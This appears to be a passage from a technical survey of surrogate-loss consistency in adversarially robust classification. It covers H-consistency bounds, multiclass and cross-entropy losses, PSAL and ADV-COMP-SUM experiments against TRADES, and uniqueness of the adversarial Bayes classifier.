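| Loss | Ψ(θ) for linear models | Ψ(θ) for all measurable functions |
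|---|---|---|
| Hinge | min{B, 1}θ | θ |
| Sigmoid, written 1 − tanh(kt) | tanh(kB)θ | θ |
| ρ-margin | min{B, ρ}θ/ρ | θ |
| Squared hinge, max{0, 1 − t}² | θ² up to θ = B, then 2Bθ − B² | θ² |

The intercept limit B appears here but W does not, because the worst input is x = 0, where the score equals b. With B = 0.5, the hinge bound has a factor of 2 because no model in the class can reach a score of 1 at that input.

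Smooth convex losses have a slower rate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) treats classes whose scores can take any real value. If a convex margin loss is twice continuously differentiable, with a slope of the right sign and positive curvature at 0, then Ψ(θ) is of order θ² near 0, so the excess error can be on the order of the square root of the surrogate excess. Since all these losses share this rate, Zhong concludes that their guarantees differ mainly in their gaps. A smooth convex loss falls outside the theorem only if it has no curvature at 0. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses with linear rates for ordinary classification and structured prediction.

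### Bounds for the supremum-based ρ-margin loss

Applying the theorem to adversarial classification requires a comparison between the adversarial 0-1 loss and its surrogate at each input. The 2021 calibration results already include one for the supremum-based ρ-margin loss. In any symmetric class, the surrogate excess at x is at least q(x) times the adversarial excess, where q(x) = min{1, a(x)/ρ} and a(x) is the largest value that the score of some function in H stays at or above throughout the ball around x.

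The linear models above include the constant function B, so a(x) is at least B at every input. The comparison therefore holds everywhere with the factor min{B, ρ}/ρ, and the theorem gives, for every distribution and every f in the class,

R_adv(f) − R*_adv(H) ≤ (ρ/min{B, ρ}) · [R_adv,φ(f) − R*_adv,φ(H) + M_adv,φ(H)] − M_adv(H).

Zhong also states a simpler corollary that omits the last term, which can only weaken the bound.

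The second class consists of the one-hidden-layer ReLU networks

f(x) = Σ u_j max{0, w_j · x + b}, with Σ|u_j| ≤ Λ, ‖w_j‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B.

The bound is the same with ΛB in place of B, because a network with zero input weights can output the constant ΛB. Zhong first states the bound with the smallest value of a(x) over all inputs, says that this value has no explicit expression, and then relaxes it to ΛB. This does not weaken the bound, because every network in the class outputs at most ΛB at x = 0, so the smallest value of a(x) is exactly ΛB.

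Without an intercept, calibration is not uniform for unit-norm linear models because a(x) can be arbitrarily close to 0. An intercept removes this obstacle, since for any given input, including the origin, some model is robust there. The factor ρ/min{B, ρ} grows without limit as B tends to 0.

For linear models, no smaller factor works for every distribution. If all the data lie at x = 0 with η > 1/2, and f is the constant −B, then the adversarial excess is 2η − 1 and the surrogate excess is (2η − 1)min{B, ρ}/ρ. Both gaps are zero because there is only one input, so the bound holds with equality.

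In the example with inputs at −0.5 and 0.5, B is 0.5 and the lowest adversarial risk in the class is 0. The table applies the bound to the model with the lowest surrogate risk:

| ρ | Lowest surrogate risk in H | Average of best conditional risks | Gap | Factor | Bound on adversarial risk | Actual adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
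| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With ρ = 0.4, the model w = 1, b = 0 has a surrogate loss of 0 at both inputs, so the gap is 0. Any model whose surrogate risk is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore has an adversarial risk of at most 0.02. With ρ = 1, a surrogate risk within 0.02 of the minimum guarantees only that the adversarial risk is at most 2(0.02 + 0.45) = 0.94.

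Zhong recommends choosing ρ below B, which makes the factor 1. This is not enough to remove the gap. In the table, ρ = 0.5 gives a factor of 1 but a gap of 0.2. A smaller ρ also makes the loss steeper between margins 0 and ρ, which weakens standard finite-sample bounds on the surrogate excess.

### No useful bound for convex or symmetric losses

The corresponding negative theorem covers the supremum-based version of every convex, non-increasing margin loss, as well as symmetric losses such as the unshifted sigmoid and ramp. As in the 2021 calibration theorem, H must contain one function that is positive throughout the ball around some input x₀ and another that is negative throughout it. H must also contain the zero function. Both classes above satisfy these conditions for B > 0.

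Zhong proves that, under these conditions, if a bound of the basic form holds for all distributions with a non-decreasing Γ, then Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t ≥ 0. Such a bound therefore cannot guarantee an adversarial excess below 1/2, even when the surrogate excess is zero.

The proof places all the data at x₀ with equally likely labels. A function with one sign throughout the ball has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is the minimum. If φ is convex, the zero function minimizes the surrogate risk, by the inequality from the 2021 calibration proof. For a symmetric loss, let m and M be the lowest and highest scores in the ball. Since m ≤ M and φ is non-increasing,

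½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) ≥ ½φ(M) + ½φ(−M),

and by symmetry the right-hand side is a constant, which the zero function attains. The zero function therefore has no surrogate excess. Its adversarial risk is 1, because Zhong counts a score of 0 as an error for either label, so Γ(0) must be at least 1/2.

The result hardly depends on that convention. For a continuous loss, functions with tiny values of both signs can again replace the zero function, and Γ(t) is still at least 1/2 for every t > 0. Correction terms don't improve the bound either, because the minimizability gap is zero for a distribution on a single input.

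Zhong writes that the losses commonly used in adversarial training "cannot benefit from any useful" H-consistency bound. This is correct for bounds that must hold for all distributions, but, like the earlier results on convex losses, it no longer holds if η = 1/2 is excluded.

### Hinge and sigmoid losses under the Massart condition

For linear models and distributions that satisfy the Massart condition with constant c, Zhong gives the bound

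R_adv(f) − R*_adv(H) ≤ ((1 + 2c)/(4c)) · [R_adv,φ(f) − R*_adv,φ(H) + M_adv,φ(H)] / T(B),

where T(B) is min{B, 1} for the supremum-based hinge loss and tanh(kB) for the supremum-based version of the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kt). For the networks, ΛB again replaces B.

The constant in the bound comes from functions that change sign in the ball. For η > 1/2, such a function has a conditional hinge risk of at least 1, while the constant function min{B, 1} has a risk of 1 − (2η − 1)min{B, 1}. The surrogate excess is therefore at least (2η − 1)min{B, 1}, and the adversarial excess is η. The ratio η/(2η − 1) is largest when the labels are as noisy as the condition allows, at η = 1/2 + c, where it equals (1 + 2c)/(4c). For functions that are negative throughout the ball, a smaller factor suffices. The sigmoid calculation is the same, with tanh(kB) in place of min{B, 1}.

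With noiseless labels, c is 1/2 and the first factor is 1. It rises to 3 at c = 0.1 and to 25.5 at c = 0.01.

The Massart condition does not make the hinge loss consistent, because it does not remove the gap. In the example with inputs at −0.5 and 0.5, the labels are noiseless and the lowest adversarial hinge risk is 0.6. The average of the best conditional hinge risks is 0.1, so the gap is 0.5. With B = 0.5, the bound doubles this gap, so even for a model that minimizes the surrogate, it only limits the adversarial excess to 1, which is true of every classifier. The models with b = 0 and b = 0.5 both minimize the hinge risk, but only the model with b = 0 is robust at both inputs.

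A larger class does not necessarily help. The same proof works for all measurable functions, with T(B) = 1. In the earlier example, with noiseless points at 0 and 1.5 and ε = 1, the functions equal to 1/n below 0.75 and −1/n elsewhere have an adversarial hinge risk only 1/n above the minimum of 1. The hinge gap is 1 and the adversarial 0-1 gap is 1/2, so the bound limits the adversarial excess to 1/n + 1 − 1/2. The actual excess is 1/2 for every n. The bound is almost exact for large n, but the difference between the gaps accounts for nearly all of its value, and increasing n reduces the surrogate risk without improving the classifier.

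### What the bounds guarantee in practice

Zhong describes the minimizability gap as a property of the class and the distribution that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". The difficulty is partly in how one writes the bound. The lowest surrogate risk and the gap always appear together, and

R_adv,φ(f) − R*_adv,φ(H) + M_adv,φ(H) = R_adv,φ(f) − E[C*_H(X)].

The lowest surrogate risk in H therefore cancels. For the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, the remaining average depends only on the label probabilities and on q(x), which has a formula for linear models. With noiseless labels, one can estimate this average from the inputs alone. The left-hand side simplifies in the same way, which gives a bound on the adversarial risk itself. This bound does not show how close f is to the most robust model in H, because that comparison requires R*_adv(H).

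When ρ ≤ B, the simplified bound is very familiar. The best conditional risk at every input is then min{η, 1 − η} for both losses, and everything except the two risks cancels, leaving

R_adv(f) ≤ R_adv,φ(f).

The earlier proof for all measurable functions starts from this. Zhong calls such cases trivial but points out that the bound is still the tightest of its kind.

His simulation illustrates this tightness. It estimates each risk from 10 million samples on the interval [−1, 1], with ε = 0.1 and f(x) = −5x. Seven-eighths of the data have label −1 and cluster just to the left of 0.1, where an adversary is only just able to flip the prediction. The other eighth lies at −1 and 1, where the model classifies it robustly. As the cluster narrows, the supremum-based ρ-margin, hinge and sigmoid risks all approach the adversarial risk of 7/8.

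When ρ > B, the H-consistency bound can be tighter or looser than the trivial inequality. If ρ = 1, B = 0.5, and all the data are at x = 0 with label +1, the constant function 0.5 has a surrogate risk of 0.5. The trivial inequality limits its adversarial risk to 0.5, while the H-consistency bound limits it to 0 because 0.5 is the lowest surrogate risk possible at that input. In the example with two inputs and ρ = 1, however, the H-consistency bound is 0.9 and the trivial bound is 0.55.

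Part of that looseness comes from using one factor for every input. The factor of 2 is necessary only near the origin. At −0.5 and 0.5, q(x) is 0.9, so a factor of 1/0.9 is enough and lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.5, the actual adversarial risk. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) develops a general theory of bounds whose factors can depend on the input and the function. These bounds still contain the minimizability gaps. In the row of the table with ρ = 0.6, the sharper factor lowers the bound only from 0.4 to 0.333, although the model that minimizes the surrogate is robust at both inputs.

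## 2022 onward: Several classes, cross-entropy and comp-sum losses

The H-consistency bounds for linear models and shallow networks assume two classes. Image classifiers usually choose among ten or more, and most adversarial training minimizes cross-entropy, the multiclass counterpart of the logistic loss. Extra classes barely change the definition of the adversarial error, but they allow many more kinds of surrogate loss, some of which are inconsistent even without an adversary.

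### Margins with several classes

A classifier for N classes gives each input x a score f(x, y) for every class y and predicts the class with the highest score. The multiclass margin

m(x, y) = f(x, y) − max f(x, y′) over y′ ≠ y

is the lead of class y over its strongest competitor. The multiclass adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 if m(x′, y) ≤ 0 at some point x′ within ε of x, and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. For two classes, the margin is the label times the difference between the two scores, which gives the binary definition again.

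Let p_y be the probability of label y at x. If f predicts one class y throughout the ball around x, its adversarial conditional risk is 1 − p_y. If the prediction changes anywhere in the ball, the risk is 1, because the adversary can move the input to cause an error when the label is the class predicted at x, and f is already wrong at x for any other label. The lowest possible risk is 1 − max p_y if some function in the hypothesis class predicts the most likely class throughout the ball.

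Surrogates are harder to analyse. The 2022 paper *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds*, which Zhong wrote with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri and restates in his thesis, covers three families. Each builds on a margin loss φ:

- max losses, φ(m(x, y))
- sum losses, the sum of φ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) over all y′ ≠ y
- constrained losses, the sum of φ(−f(x, y′)) over all y′ ≠ y, where the scores must add up to 0.

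With two classes and no adversary, the conditional risk at an input depends on one number, and calculus gives its minimum. With N classes, the risk depends on N scores, and for the constrained losses its minimum has no explicit formula. The 2022 proofs do not compute the minimum. For the constrained losses, they compare f with a second function that differs from f only in the scores of the predicted class and the most likely class. The minimum is at most the second function's risk, so f's risk minus the second function's risk is a lower bound on the surrogate excess of f.

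### Which losses have bounds

The first three columns of results show which losses have a useful H-consistency bound in ordinary classification, and the last shows what remains when an adversary can move the input:

| φ | Max | Sum | Constrained | Supremum-based versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no | no | yes | none |
| Squared hinge | no | yes | yes | none |
| Exponential | no | yes | yes | none |
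| ρ-margin | yes | yes | yes | all three |

The max hinge loss fails even without an adversary when no class has a majority. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all scores are equal, the conditional risk is 1. Raising the first class's score by s, for s up to 1, changes the risk to 0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s. A tie therefore has lower risk than the correct prediction. This can't happen with two classes, because one label always has a majority unless the two are equally likely.

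With an adversary, every convex, non-increasing φ fails in all three families, for the same reason as in the binary case. Suppose all the data lies at one input and two of the N labels are equally likely. Each loss is convex in the scores, so averaging a function with a copy that swaps the two labels' scores cannot raise the surrogate risk. The averaged function ties the two labels everywhere, so its adversarial risk is 1, while a function that predicts one of them throughout the ball has an adversarial risk of 1/2. The argument covers linear models with intercepts as well as all measurable functions.

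The ρ-margin loss works because it is capped. Its max and constrained versions are at least 1 whenever the adversary succeeds. For the constrained version, this is because the scores sum to 0, so the highest score is never negative. If the hypothesis class can give any label a large enough lead throughout the ball, the lowest conditional risk of both versions is 1 − max p_y, the same as for the adversarial 0-1 loss. The excess adversarial risk at an input therefore never exceeds the excess surrogate risk.

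The sum version needs a longer proof because its minimum conditional risk is higher. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ρ = 1, and the scores are always at least 1 apart. The loss for a label is then the number of classes that score above it, and the minimum conditional risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.

| Order of the classes in the ball, highest score first | Excess adversarial risk | Excess surrogate risk |
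|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 throughout | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 throughout | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 at x, but 2, 1, 3 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the second row shows, the sum loss also penalizes a wrong order among the losing classes, which has no effect on the error.

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, prove the comparison for the supremum-based sum loss in general. Their theorem also allows φ to fall from 1 to 0 along a curve instead of a straight line. It makes two assumptions about H. H must be symmetric, which means that the same functions are available as scores for every class. It must also be locally ρ-consistent: for every input x, some function in H keeps the N scores in the same order throughout the ball around x, with gaps of at least ρ between them. Then, for every distribution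 and every f in H,

R_adv(f) − R*_adv(H) ≤ R_sum(f) − R*_sum(H) + M_sum(H) − M_adv(H),

where M again stands for the minimizability gap.

The second assumption becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. For linear models with intercepts between −B and B, all N scores at the origin lie in an interval of length 2B, so ρ can be at most 2B/(N − 1). With ten classes and B = 1, this limit is about 0.22. Linear models without intercepts never satisfy the assumption if the origin is a possible input, because all their scores are 0 there.

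### Cross-entropy and its relatives

Cross-entropy belongs to none of the three families, because it takes the logarithm of a sum over classes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, place it in a family they call comp-sum losses, in which an outer function is composed with such a sum:

ℓ_τ(f, x, y) = Φ_τ(Σ e^(f(x, y′) − f(x, y))), summed over y′ ≠ y.

The outer function is Φ_τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ) for τ ≥ 0, or log(1 + u) when τ = 1. (This τ has nothing to do with the shift in the shifted odd losses.) Adding 1 to the sum gives 1/q, where q is the probability that the network's softmax output assigns to the correct class. Every comp-sum loss is therefore a function of q:

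| τ | Loss | Formula | Value at q = 0.1 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | 1/q − 1 | 9.00 | 87.37% | 57.87% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | −log q | 2.30 | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| 1.5 | Generalized cross-entropy | 2(1 − √q) | 1.37 | 92.03% | 69.87% |
| 2 | Mean absolute error | 1 − q | 0.90 | 90.35% | 8.99% |

The accuracies are averages over three runs of ordinary classification with a 34-layer residual network. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but has 100 classes.

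Mao and colleagues prove H-consistency bounds for all these losses without an adversary, provided that H is symmetric and its scores can take any real value. When the minimizability gaps vanish, an excess cross-entropy risk of t limits the excess error to √(2t), regardless of the number of classes, N. For the mean absolute error the limit is Nt, which is smaller when t is small. On CIFAR-100, however, the mean absolute error reached an accuracy of only 9%, compared with 71% for cross-entropy. They attribute this to the factor N and to the difficulty of minimizing the loss with deep networks.

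### What is known about adversarial cross-entropy

Standard adversarial training minimizes the largest cross-entropy in the ball around each example. This loss is not consistent over all measurable functions, for any number of classes. With two classes, it is the supremum-based logistic loss of the difference between the scores, which the uniform-ball example shows is inconsistent. The same distribution is a counterexample with more classes if the other labels have probability zero. The averaging argument for convex losses also applies to cross-entropy, so no useful H-consistency bound holds for all distributions.

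The earlier positive result for distributions whose lowest adversarial risk is 0 carries over to several classes. If the adversary can make some other class score at least as high as the correct one, then q is at most 1/2 at that point and the cross-entropy is at least log 2. Hence, for any number of classes and every f,

R_adv(f) ≤ (adversarial cross-entropy risk of f) / log 2.

Adversarial cross-entropy is consistent within H if H does not limit the size of the scores and some network in H has a positive margin throughout the ball around almost every example. This follows from the earlier scaling argument.

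Awasthi and colleagues argue that this kind of separation is realistic for image data, because networks can reach 100% adversarial accuracy when the training set includes the test images. They use the assumption to support their own losses, but it also supports adversarial cross-entropy. A network that fits every available image may still make errors on new ones, so their observation doesn't show that the underlying distribution is separable.

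### Deriving the smooth adversarial losses

The ρ-margin loss has bounds but is hard to minimize, because its slope is 0 at negative margins. Both 2023 papers therefore replace it with an upper bound that is easier to optimize. Mao and colleagues start from the adversarial comp-sum ρ-margin loss, which is the largest value of

Φ_τ(Σ φ_ρ(f(x′, y) − f(x′, y′))), summed over y′ ≠ y,

over all x′ within ε of x, where φ_ρ is the ρ-margin loss. Let D(x) be the list of the N − 1 differences f(x, y) − f(x, y′). The derivation separates the loss at x from the increase that the adversary can cause:

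1. The slope of Φ_τ is never more than 1, so the increase in the loss is at most the increase in the sum inside it.
2. The slope of φ_ρ is never steeper than 1/ρ, so the sum increases by at most 1/ρ times the total absolute change in the differences.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that total is at most √(N − 1) times the Euclidean length of D(x′) − D(x).
4. At x itself, φ_ρ(t) ≤ e^(−t/ρ), so the unperturbed loss is at most the ordinary comp-sum loss of the scores divided by ρ.

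Together these steps give the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss

ℓ_τ(f/ρ, x, y) + ν max ‖D(x′) − D(x)‖, with ν ≥ √(N − 1)/ρ.

The first term rewards accuracy on the unperturbed input. The second penalizes any change in the score differences within the ball, even one that increases the correct class's lead.

Awasthi and colleagues derive similar losses from the max, sum and constrained families. For their experiments they use the sum family, because the max loss is not differentiable and the constraint on the scores does not suit softmax networks. They call the resulting method PSAL, for "principled smooth adversarial loss", while Mao and colleagues call theirs ADV-COMP-SUM. (The main text of the PSAL paper omits the factor √(N − 1) in the condition on ν, but the appendix includes it.)

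For the ρ-margin version, Mao and colleagues state a bound under the same two assumptions on H:

R_adv(f) − R*_adv(H) ≤ (1/Φ_τ(1)) · [R_ρ(f) − R*_ρ(H) + M_ρ(H)] − M_adv(H),

where R_ρ is the adversarial comp-sum ρ-margin risk. The paper prints the factor as Φ_τ(1) instead of its reciprocal, which cannot be right when τ > 0. With two classes, τ = 1 and a single noiseless input that f misclassifies by a wide margin, the excess surrogate risk is log 2, so the printed bound would limit the error to (log 2)², or 0.48, when the error is 1. The argument in the proof gives the reciprocal, which is 1.44 for τ = 1.

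### The smooth losses are not consistent either

Since the smooth loss is never smaller than the ρ-margin version, both papers replace R_ρ(f) with the smooth loss's risk, but they keep R*_ρ(H), the lowest risk of the ρ-margin version, on the right-hand side. The result is a valid upper bound on the adversarial error, but not an H-consistency bound for the smooth loss, because minimizing the smooth risk may not bring it down to R*_ρ(H).

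The smooth version of cross-entropy is inconsistent over all measurable functions. The functions f_n from the uniform-ball example, which take tiny values of both signs in the ball, show this when all the data lie at 0 with two equally likely labels and f_n is the first class's score minus the second's. As n grows, the penalty vanishes and the smooth risk tends to its minimum, log 2, while the adversarial risk stays at 1. The lowest ρ-margin risk here is (log 2)/2, so the corrected bound on the excess adversarial risk tends to 1/2, which equals the actual excess. The sum losses in PSAL fail on the same example because the logistic and exponential functions they use are also convex.

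Awasthi and colleagues nevertheless present consistency as an advantage over TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for changes in the network's output within the ball. They construct two distributions on which, for unit-norm linear models, TRADES is inconsistent for every value of its trade-off parameter λ, while a smooth loss is consistent.

The first example has four noiseless points in the plane, with ε = 0.1. The points (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109) have label +1, and their reflections through the origin have label −1. The linear model whose weight vector points straight down is robust, because its margin is 0.109 at every point. When almost all the data lie at the two outer points, TRADES selects a model whose weight vector points almost directly at the outer point labeled +1. Its margin at the two inner points is then only about 0.012, so an adversary can flip its predictions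 at both.

The smooth loss in this comparison uses the non-convex ρ-margin loss for φ, whereas the PSAL experiments use convex functions. For unit-norm linear models, its penalty is a constant, ε/ρ, so minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the plain ρ-margin loss. Awasthi and colleagues set ρ to 0.109, the exact gap between the data and the best boundary, as in the earlier Segments simulation. In their second example, which has noisy labels on a circle, only ρ = 0.3 puts the minimizer at the correct angle. They thus tune the smooth loss to each distribution and show that the other loss fails at every setting.

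With the logistic function from the experiments, the smooth loss fails on the four points, as TRADES does. Allowing weight vectors of any length reverses the comparison, making TRADES consistent here but not the smooth loss. Scaling up the downward model drives the TRADES objective to 0, and the objective can be close to 0 only if few examples are vulnerable. The same argument applies to the supremum-based logistic loss. Scaling doesn't help minimize the smooth logistic loss in the same way because its penalty, νε‖w‖, grows with the weights. With ρ = ν = 1, base-2 logarithms and 90% of the data at the outer points, its minimizer points about 11° below the horizontal. A robust model has to point at least 66° below it, so the inner 10% remain vulnerable.

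### Experiments against TRADES

Both papers compare their methods with a carefully tuned version of TRADES by Gowal and colleagues (2020), which at the time had the best published results without extra or generated training data. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), and the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 convolutional layers, each 16 times the standard width. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

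| Dataset and network | Clean: TRADES | Clean: PSAL | Clean: ADV-COMP-SUM | AutoAttack: TRADES | AutoAttack: PSAL | AutoAttack: ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.63% | 86.16% | 57.05% | 57.46% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 86.71% | 85.59% | 56.70% | 57.13% | 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 86.07% | 84.50% | 55.19% | 55.66% | 55.79% |
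| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 62.25% | 63.10% | 29.93% | 30.63% | 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 94.31% | 93.98% | 57.84% | 58.08% | 58.13% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. Both new methods beat TRADES in every row, on clean and on attacked images, so they do not trade one kind of accuracy for the other. The robust gains are small, from 0.24 to 0.70 percentage points for PSAL and from 0.29 to 1.12 for ADV-COMP-SUM. On SVHN, the PSAL gain of 0.24 points is 12 of the 5,000 test images used. The PSAL paper reports standard deviations between runs of 0.19 points for TRADES and 0.15 for PSAL, so the gain is less than twice either figure.

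The gains look much larger under a weaker attack, 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the margin. On CIFAR-10 with the largest network, TRADES has an accuracy of 57.90%, PSAL 59.01% and ADV-COMP-SUM 59.35%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls by 0.85 points for TRADES and by about 1.6 for each of the new methods, so roughly half of their apparent advantage disappears.

### Whether consistency explains the gains

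The smooth losses are inconsistent, and the experiments also use settings that the theory does not cover. With ten classes and ρ = 1, the derivation requires ν to be at least 3, but both papers set it to 1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For CIFAR-100, Awasthi and colleagues use ρ = 0.3 and ν = 6, where ν should be at least about 33. Mao and colleagues report ρ = ν = 1 as their default, although 100 classes would require ν to be at least about 10. PSAL also squares the length of D(x′) − D(x), which makes the penalty smaller whenever that length is below 1. Awasthi and colleagues justify the square by an equivalence that holds for convex problems, but training a deep network is a nonconvex problem.

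The losses in the experiments are therefore not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the ρ-margin loss, so the theorem may not apply to them. Neither paper reports training a network with the ρ-margin loss itself, which would have tested the theory more directly.

Other differences from TRADES could explain the results. All three methods add a penalty for changes within the ball to an ordinary loss, but TRADES measures changes in the predicted probabilities, whereas the new methods measure changes in the scores. A confident network's probabilities hardly change when its scores do, so the two penalties act on different examples. Training length may also matter for PSAL. Awasthi and colleagues trained it for 800 epochs, while Mao and colleagues, who say they followed the training procedure of Gowal and colleagues exactly, trained for 400. If the TRADES baseline also had 400 epochs, PSAL had twice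 as much training.

Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 for the published figures and found that other common values, including τ = 1, gave similar results. This also suggests that the gains come from something the variants share, such as the penalty on score changes or the tuning, rather than from the particular comp-sum loss.

### Attackers who maximize the wrong quantity

With more than two classes, the attack can also maximize the wrong objective. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the usual formulation of adversarial training, in which the defender minimizes a surrogate loss and the attacker maximizes the same loss. The defender has a reason to minimize an upper bound on the error, since a low bound implies a low error, but maximizing that bound does not guarantee that the attacker will find errors.

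A three-class example shows the problem. Suppose class 1 is correct and the attacker can reach two points:

| Point | Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy | Margin in log-probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.29 | correct |
| B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.11 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and concludes that the network withstands the attack, while one who minimizes the margin chooses B and finds the error. This conflict cannot arise with two classes, because cross-entropy is then a decreasing function of the margin. The possible discrepancy grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, cross-entropy can be almost log 10 (about 2.3) for a correct prediction and as low as log 2 (about 0.69) for a wrong one.

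Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the smallest margin, and the defender minimizes a surrogate loss at the point the attacker finds. Because the margin compares the correct class with its strongest competitor, the attacker can search for the best perturbation toward each wrong class separately and keep the one with the smallest margin. Any perturbation with a negative margin causes a misclassification, so the attacker's objective agrees with the adversarial 0-1 loss.

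They claim that the standard surrogate-based relaxation "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This is too strong if the attacker finds the largest cross-entropy in the ball, because the adversarial error is then at most the average adversarial cross-entropy divided by log 2. This bound is often useless, however, since it exceeds 1 as soon as the average is above 0.69. The objection is stronger when one counts errors at the points with the highest cross-entropy, because that count can be too low, as at point A.

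The smooth losses are open to the same criticism. During training, their attacker looks for the largest change in the score differences, whether that change harms or helps the correct class. To choose the final network and measure its robustness, however, both 2023 papers use an attack on the margin, in addition to AutoAttack.

Robey and colleagues report that their attack matches and sometimes outperforms the best existing attacks. Training with it gives about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but avoids robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness that usually occurs late in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the paper as a chapter, calls the training algorithm BETA and describes its robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive. The results suggest that the attacker's objective matters more for the stability of training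 than for the robustness a network can reach. If the objective were the main reason that adversarially trained networks make so many errors, correcting it should have made them clearly more robust than standard adversarial training does.

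## 2024 to 2025: When convex losses are consistent

Most adversarial training minimizes a convex loss, and no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. But the two-class counterexamples are unusual. In the uniform-ball example, both labels are equally likely at every input. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) determined exactly which distributions make a convex loss inconsistent when the data have a density. The paper appeared in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025.

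The learner may again use any measurable function, and φ meets the same assumptions as in the 2023 theorem on consistency. The new theorem covers losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), which include all convex losses and the unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for a given distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, a weakened form of uniqueness. Because this condition does not involve φ, the hinge, logistic, exponential, ramp and sigmoid losses are either all consistent or all inconsistent on any distribution with a density.

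The printed theorem omits the assumption that φ is consistent in ordinary classification, which both halves of its proof use. Without this assumption, the theorem is false for the convex loss with a kink at 0 from the 2006 paper. If the label is +1 with probability 0.6 at every input, always predicting +1 is the unique optimum, but a score of 0 everywhere minimizes the surrogate risk and predicts −1.

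### Equivalence up to degeneracy

In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they disagree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. But two such classifiers can have different adversarial risks. On the uniform ball, for example, changing a constant classifier at a single point raises its adversarial risk from 1/2 to 1.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proposed a replacement. Let A₁ and A₂ be the regions where two adversarial Bayes classifiers predict +1. The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set E with

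A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ E ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also the +1 region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, wherever the two classifiers disagree, one can choose the prediction freely at each point without raising the adversarial risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two of them are equivalent.

An example from the paper shows how much freedom this can allow. Let p₊ and p₋ be the densities of the positive and negative examples, each multiplied by the frequency of its class. Suppose p₋ is 1/5 on [−1/4, 1/4] and p₊ is 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1], so a tenth of the data is negative and there is no label noise. With ε = 0.15, always predicting +1 achieves the minimum adversarial risk, 0.1.

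Changing the prediction to −1 on any subset S of [−0.1, 0.1], however irregular, leaves the adversarial risk at 0.1. An adversary cannot move a positive example into S, because every positive example is more than 0.15 away. The change also doesn't protect any negative example, because the ball around each one is 0.3 wide and cannot fit inside S. Frank calls a set like [−0.1, 0.1] degenerate.

The choice affects accuracy without an attack. Predicting −1 on all of [−0.1, 0.1] lowers the ordinary error from 0.1 to 0.06. The difference is (1 − 4ε)/10. Frank gives it as (2/5)(1 − 4ε), or nearly 1/5 when ε is close to 1/8, which cannot be right because negative examples make up only a tenth of the data.

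### Ties under an optimal attack

As before, let η′ be the probability of the label +1 at each point of the attacked data. For data with a density and ε > 0, Frank proves that the following statements are equivalent:

- The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.
- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same adversarial error on the negative examples.
- Under some optimal attack, the points with η′ = 1/2 have probability zero.

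The second statement gives a quick way to refute uniqueness. All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same total adversarial risk, so it is enough to find two that divide it differently between the classes. The third statement is more useful for proving uniqueness, since it requires only a single attack.

In the example with ε = 0.15, one attack moves the negative examples between 0 and 0.25 to the right by 0.125, and the positive examples between 0.25 and 0.5 to the left by the same distance. It mirrors these moves on the other side. Both groups then cover the points from 0.125 to 0.375, with three positive examples for every negative one, so η′ is 0.75 there. The Bayes risk of the attacked data is 0.1, which equals the adversarial risk of always predicting +1, so the attack is optimal. It also creates no ties.

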